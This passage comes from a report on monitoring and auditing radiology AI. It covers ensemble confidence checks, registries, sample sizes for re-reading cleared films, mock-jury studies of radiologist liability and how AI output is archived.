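A hospital can also use other models to check a commercial product, without access to the product's scores or internal workings. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to detect haemorrhage on head CT. Each network gives its own yes or no, and the share that agree with the commercial product serves as a measure of confidence.

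The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared product:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, and it accompanied 77% of the product's errors. The check would not have caught the other 138 errors, which mostly involved very faint bleeding or harmless features that look like blood. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that 117 of these 138 were haemorrhages that the product and all five networks missed.

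The test set contained a far higher proportion of haemorrhages than hospital scans do. At a prevalence of 5%, the paper's figures imply that about 2.2% of the product's "no haemorrhage" answers would be wrong, or about 0.9% of those on which all five networks agreed. Even the lower rate, about nine missed haemorrhages per 1,000 cleared scans, is too high to leave those scans unread.

The method works better for checking positive results than negative ones. At 5% prevalence, if radiologists corrected every error among the positive results that the networks flagged as doubtful, accuracy on positive results would rise by 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For negative results, where software that clears normal scans most needs help, the gain would be only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

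A department could also track how often all five networks agree. A sudden fall on one scanner would be reason to investigate. But the networks may all misread a new scanner's images in the same way, which would keep agreement high. The networks also need a lot of labelled data. Fang and colleagues trained on 18,370 scans and found that the benefit levelled off only after about 10,000.

### What a national registry can add

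If an AI's agreement with radiologists' reports falls at one hospital, staff there can't easily tell whether the product or their own equipment is responsible. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that can compare hospitals using the same product. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) explains that hospitals send in the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and details of each scan, with the patients' identities removed. A language model turns the reports into labels, and the registry calculates how often the AI agrees with them. Local staff can then open the images behind each disagreement.

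These accounts describe the method but report no agreement rates and no cases of the registry catching drift. The scanner upgrade that Coombs and colleagues discuss is hypothetical. The registry began in late 2024, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were participating fully at an early stage.

The registry also can't reveal a haemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologist miss, because it counts the case as agreement. The College's list of twelve uses that the registry covers includes pneumothorax and breast density, but not breast cancer detection or the clearing of normal chest X-rays. The College's description of the data doesn't mention refusals, so two products could have the same agreement rate even if one answers far fewer cases.

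The College also advises hospitals to decide in advance when they would stop using a product. In December 2026 it announced an accreditation programme for departments that use AI, which will assess how they monitor it. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reports that ten pilot sites will start in 2027.

### How many cleared films to read again

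To estimate how often the AI misses disease, a department has to re-read a random sample of the films the AI cleared. Suppose the AI normally misses disease in 0.1% of these films, and the department wants to detect a rise to 0.3%. The department decides in advance how many misses in the sample will raise an alarm, keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

| Cleared films re-read | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 0.3% |
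|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 3.7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 3,030 | 7 | 3.5% | 80% |
| 3,930 | 8 | 4.7% | 90% |

The department needs to re-read about 3,030 films for an 80% chance of noticing the rise in misses. That sample should contain about three misses at the old rate and nine at the new one. The department can stop early if it finds a seventh miss, which takes about 2,330 films on average at the higher rate.

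These numbers hold only if the second reader finds every miss. If the reader finds only 80% of them, the sample has to grow to about 3,790. Rarer misses also need larger samples. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about 0.017% of the examinations tagged normal, and noticing a tripling of that rate would take about 17,600 examinations.

The timing of the audit matters as much as its size. Suppose the AI clears 20,000 films a year. If the department re-reads 15% of them, it takes a full year to reach 3,000, and by then the higher miss rate has caused about 40 extra misses. If it instead re-reads every cleared film after a scanner or software upgrade, it reaches 3,030 in about eight weeks, and the radiologists would catch most of the misses in time to help those patients. The work takes about 50 hours, assuming one minute per film.

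Ten hospitals using the same product could together detect a fault in a new model version if each re-read 303 films. They would probably overlook a fault that affected only one hospital's scanner, because it would add less than one expected miss to the total.

Reviewing only the cases in which the AI and the radiologist disagree takes less work, but it can hide a decline in the AI's performance. Suppose an AI misses 20 cancers during a silent trial. If radiologists find 71% of them, as they did without AI in Taib's experiment, the audit has 14 disagreements to review. The AI then goes live and misses 30. If radiologists now find only 39% of them, as they did with AI in that experiment, the audit has only about 12 disagreements to review, even though the AI is missing more cancers.

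A sound audit would review every disagreement between the AI and the radiologist. It would also have a second reader check a random sample of the films on which they agreed or that nobody read. The second reader should not know what the AI decided. That reader may stop looking carefully after hundreds of normal films in a row, so the department can mix in old films with confirmed disease, count how many the reader finds, and use that share to correct the estimated miss rate.

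## Surveys and mock trials: liability and trust when decisions are logged

An audit that reviews every disagreement between the AI and the radiologist also produces a list of the radiologist's possible mistakes. If a patient in one of these cases sues, the log entry could become evidence in court. Researchers have started to use members of the public as mock jurors to test how damaging such evidence would be.

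### Mock jurors and the finding that the AI flagged

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed something on a scan and faced a lawsuit. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a brain haemorrhage and 682 about a cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These are the shares who said no, and so sided with the patient:

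| Version of the story | Brain haemorrhage | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged a finding that the radiologist missed, mock-trial verdicts against the radiologist were more common than without AI, by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. When the AI also missed the finding, the verdicts were about the same as without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the first effect an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right.

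Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist a good deal in the haemorrhage case. In the cancer case the gains were only 6 to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people per group. The researchers think that any reminder of the AI's imperfection makes jurors more forgiving of human errors. But jurors told the 1% figure, which is the selective risk of the AI's "normal" answers, may instead conclude that a haemorrhage missed by such a reliable system was very hard to see. An experiment that told participants the error rate was 20% could separate the two explanations, because the higher rate should help the radiologist more under the first and less under the second.

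Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group gave 282 people a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a clot-dissolving drug. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told that the radiologist had read it both before and after.

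To use that defence, a hospital needs a log that shows the radiologist's first verdict and when the AI's output appeared. Vara MG already delays its warning until after the first verdict. The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* recommends that the AI's analysis be available before anyone starts reading, but a department could still hide it until the radiologist has entered a first opinion. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double read would help if the AI had also missed the finding.

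The penalty could also change how radiologists read scans. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird said that it discourages them from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests. In a screening programme, this would mean more recalls, an effect the replay studies do not account for.

Experiments on treatment decisions found a related pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested 2,000 US adults, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in two countries. Both studies described a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 1,202 US laypeople rated the reasonableness of the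 doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. The ratings from 248 German physicians were 6.03 and 5.31. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the penalty for rejecting AI advice may not be limited to lay juries. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, following and rejecting it were rated about equally.

The participants all read a short text and answered alone, without lawyers, witnesses or a discussion. Discussion might make the effect larger. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the haemorrhage experiment, about 56% of juries would start with a majority siding with the patient without AI, and about 92% would when the AI had flagged the bleed. But a real patient must also prove that the miss caused the harm, and an expert witness could explain why the radiologist dismissed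 the flag.

Few real verdicts exist to check the mock trials against, because most malpractice cases settle out of court. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 claims over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error and recent payments averaged $344,197. These figures don't show how much an AI flag adds to a payment. The mock trials may first affect settlements, since a hospital's lawyers can use them to estimate how a jury would react.

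### A case logged as "AI declined"

The AI did not decline to answer in any of these experiments, and nobody appears to have published a mock trial in which it did. The existing results allow several guesses. Jurors might side with the patient about 56% of the time in the haemorrhage case if they treat a refusal as if the hospital had no AI. That share could move towards 73% if they see the refusal as a warning the radiologist should have heeded, or fall to 50% or below if they conclude that the scan was difficult even for a machine.

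The wording of a logged refusal could matter as much as the refusal itself. A message that about one in five such films show disease might help the radiologist read more carefully, but it would be awkward evidence if the radiologist then spent ten seconds on the film. Scores the radiologist never sees are also a risk. If the software deferred a film with a score of 0.75, the patient's lawyer could argue that the score was a flag. The radiologist's best defence would be the log field that records what was on the screen.

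Researchers could test this by adding three versions to the original story: the AI declined to answer, it declined and gave the rate of disease in similar films, or it declined with a high score that was discovered later. About 130 people per version, as in the first experiment, would be enough to distinguish 56% from 73%. Distinguishing 56% from 64% would take about 580 per version.

### Whether to keep the AI's marks

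Well before the current systems, radiologists were arguing about whether to archive the output of computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Ridley (2015), in *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, reports that Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich of the University of Maryland wanted hospitals to keep the marks. They argued that anything a radiologist uses to reach a diagnosis belongs in the medical record, and that a hospital that discards it may struggle to defend itself against a charge of spoliation (destroying evidence). They also expected future readers to benefit from seeing which areas the software had marked. They advised saving the version number too, because newer software may find more.

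Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who often wrote about the law, suggested discarding the marks. Berlin compared them to informal advice from a colleague, which is not a medical record and so falls outside the rule on spoliation. Siegel and Mezrich replied that radiologists bill for CAD but not for a chat with a colleague. Berlin did not share the worry about newer software, thinking no judge would let a lawyer use a later version to re-diagnose an old mammogram.

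In a 2013 online survey by Mezrich and Siegel, 81% of 47 respondents worried that archived CAD results might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability, and only 23% generally archived them. The sample was small, but the worry persists. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Should Breast Radiologists Save AI Output In PACS?* (2026), radiologist Wendie Berg lists legal considerations and rapidly changing algorithms among the factors to weigh.

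The American College of Radiology says its Council approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in 2026. The version put to the Council advises against storing AI output permanently unless a qualified reader has worked it into the report. It also recommends that practices log when readers accept, reject or override the output. An AI mark that a reader dismissed could therefore be missing from the patient's record but present in a quality log. It is unclear whether that would keep the mark out of court. Many US states shield peer-review records from malpractice suits, but an automatic log may not qualify for that protection.

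The mock trials support the fear of keeping the AI's marks, since a dismissed flag did hurt the radiologist's defence. But deleting the marks can also remove evidence that would help the defence. In the haemorrhage case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false. A hospital can calculate its own false-flag rate only if it keeps every flag, including the ones its radiologists dismissed. A PRAIM radiologist sued over a dismissed safety-net alert could then point out that, on the evidence so far, about nine in ten of those alerts were false alarms.

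Keeping everything therefore looks like the better policy, provided the log includes the software version and what the reader saw. Nobody has tested how jurors react to a hospital that deleted its AI output, but they seem unlikely to view it favourably. The Royal College's draft prefers formats in which readers can switch the marks off, so a hospital can keep the marks without permanently covering the image.

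### Surveys on AI that reads alone

Verboom of the Dutch replay study told RSNA that several studies have found women positive about AI in breast screening, although most still want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The press release gives no percentages or sample sizes. This preference is compatible with MASAI's design but not with the autonomous use that Vara now sells in Europe.

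A stated preference doesn't show what women would do. Someone who prefers a radiologist might still accept an AI-only result if the alternative were a three-week wait. Whether fewer women would attend matters more to a screening programme, which could find out by comparing attendance before and after a change, or between areas with and without it.

Radiologists have mostly used AI as an assistant, so their opinions about AI that reads images alone don't come from experience with it. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports on a survey of 215 breast radiologists, 47% of whom had adopted AI for cancer detection and used it as decision support. Only 34.7% of users reported fewer recalls, although 59.3% of non-users expected them.

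Physicians are also divided about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes, found the same division, but only four of the studies it covered explored liability and only three explored malpractice.

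### Who answers for an error

No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when imaging AI wrongly clears a film, defers it or fails to process it, so general law applies. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that in Europe, a patient who sues a radiologist must show harm, fault and a causal link between them. A patient who sues a manufacturer over a product must show that it was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

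When nobody has read an accepted case, only the manufacturer and the hospital are left to sue. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that the manufacturer's liability grows as software makes more judgements without supervision. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the retina software IDx-DR, takes a similar view. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* says he holds the developer at fault if the clinician used the software properly, and the clinician at fault if the software only assisted. The hospital would still be liable for its own mistakes, such as using an outdated threshold or running the software on patients outside the approved group.

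The patient could also lose against both the manufacturer and the hospital. Suppose the manufacturer states that one in 400 films the software clears contains a significant finding, and the log shows that the hospital used the right version and threshold on the right type of patient. The software then worked as described and the hospital used it correctly, so a patient whose finding was missed may be unable to prove either a defect or a fault. A hospital could close this gap by negotiating a contract that requires the manufacturer to compensate such patients anyway.

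Logs will matter more under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of such a breach. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply to medical devices, they could therefore help patients win cases.

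Liability for a deferred case is closest to that in an ordinary malpractice case, because a radiologist read the film and signed the report. Under the Royal College's draft, radiologists keep legal responsibility for interpretation whether or not they used AI. The American practice parameter places liability on both the practice and the reader, but says it isn't meant to set a legal standard. The AI gave no answer that could be wrong, so a claim against its manufacturer would need some other fault, such as a bug that hid a confident warning. The hospital might be liable if the deferred film waited too long for a reader.

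A technical rejection is mainly the responsibility of the hospital, which has to make sure that a person reads the image. In the Royal College's example of the child with a brain haemorrhage, the manufacturer might share the blame if its software showed no notice that it had not assessed the scan. A radiologist who saw such a notice and ignored it would be in a weaker legal position. The American text encourages but does not require manufacturers to report rejections and the reasons for them.

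When several parties share the fault, a jury may not divide it as the law intends. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US participants cases of harm from generative AI, none involving medical imaging. About 36% assigned some blame to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how this was calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed the system. In radiology, the user would be the radiologist or the hospital.

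The rules on payment can again change who bears the loss. Suppose a patient wins $300,000, with the manufacturer 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. Under proportionate liability, the manufacturer owes $210,000 and the hospital $90,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $300,000 from the hospital, which protects the patient if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The hospital then has to recover $210,000 from the manufacturer, and the scores and thresholds it needs as evidence may be on the manufacturer's servers.
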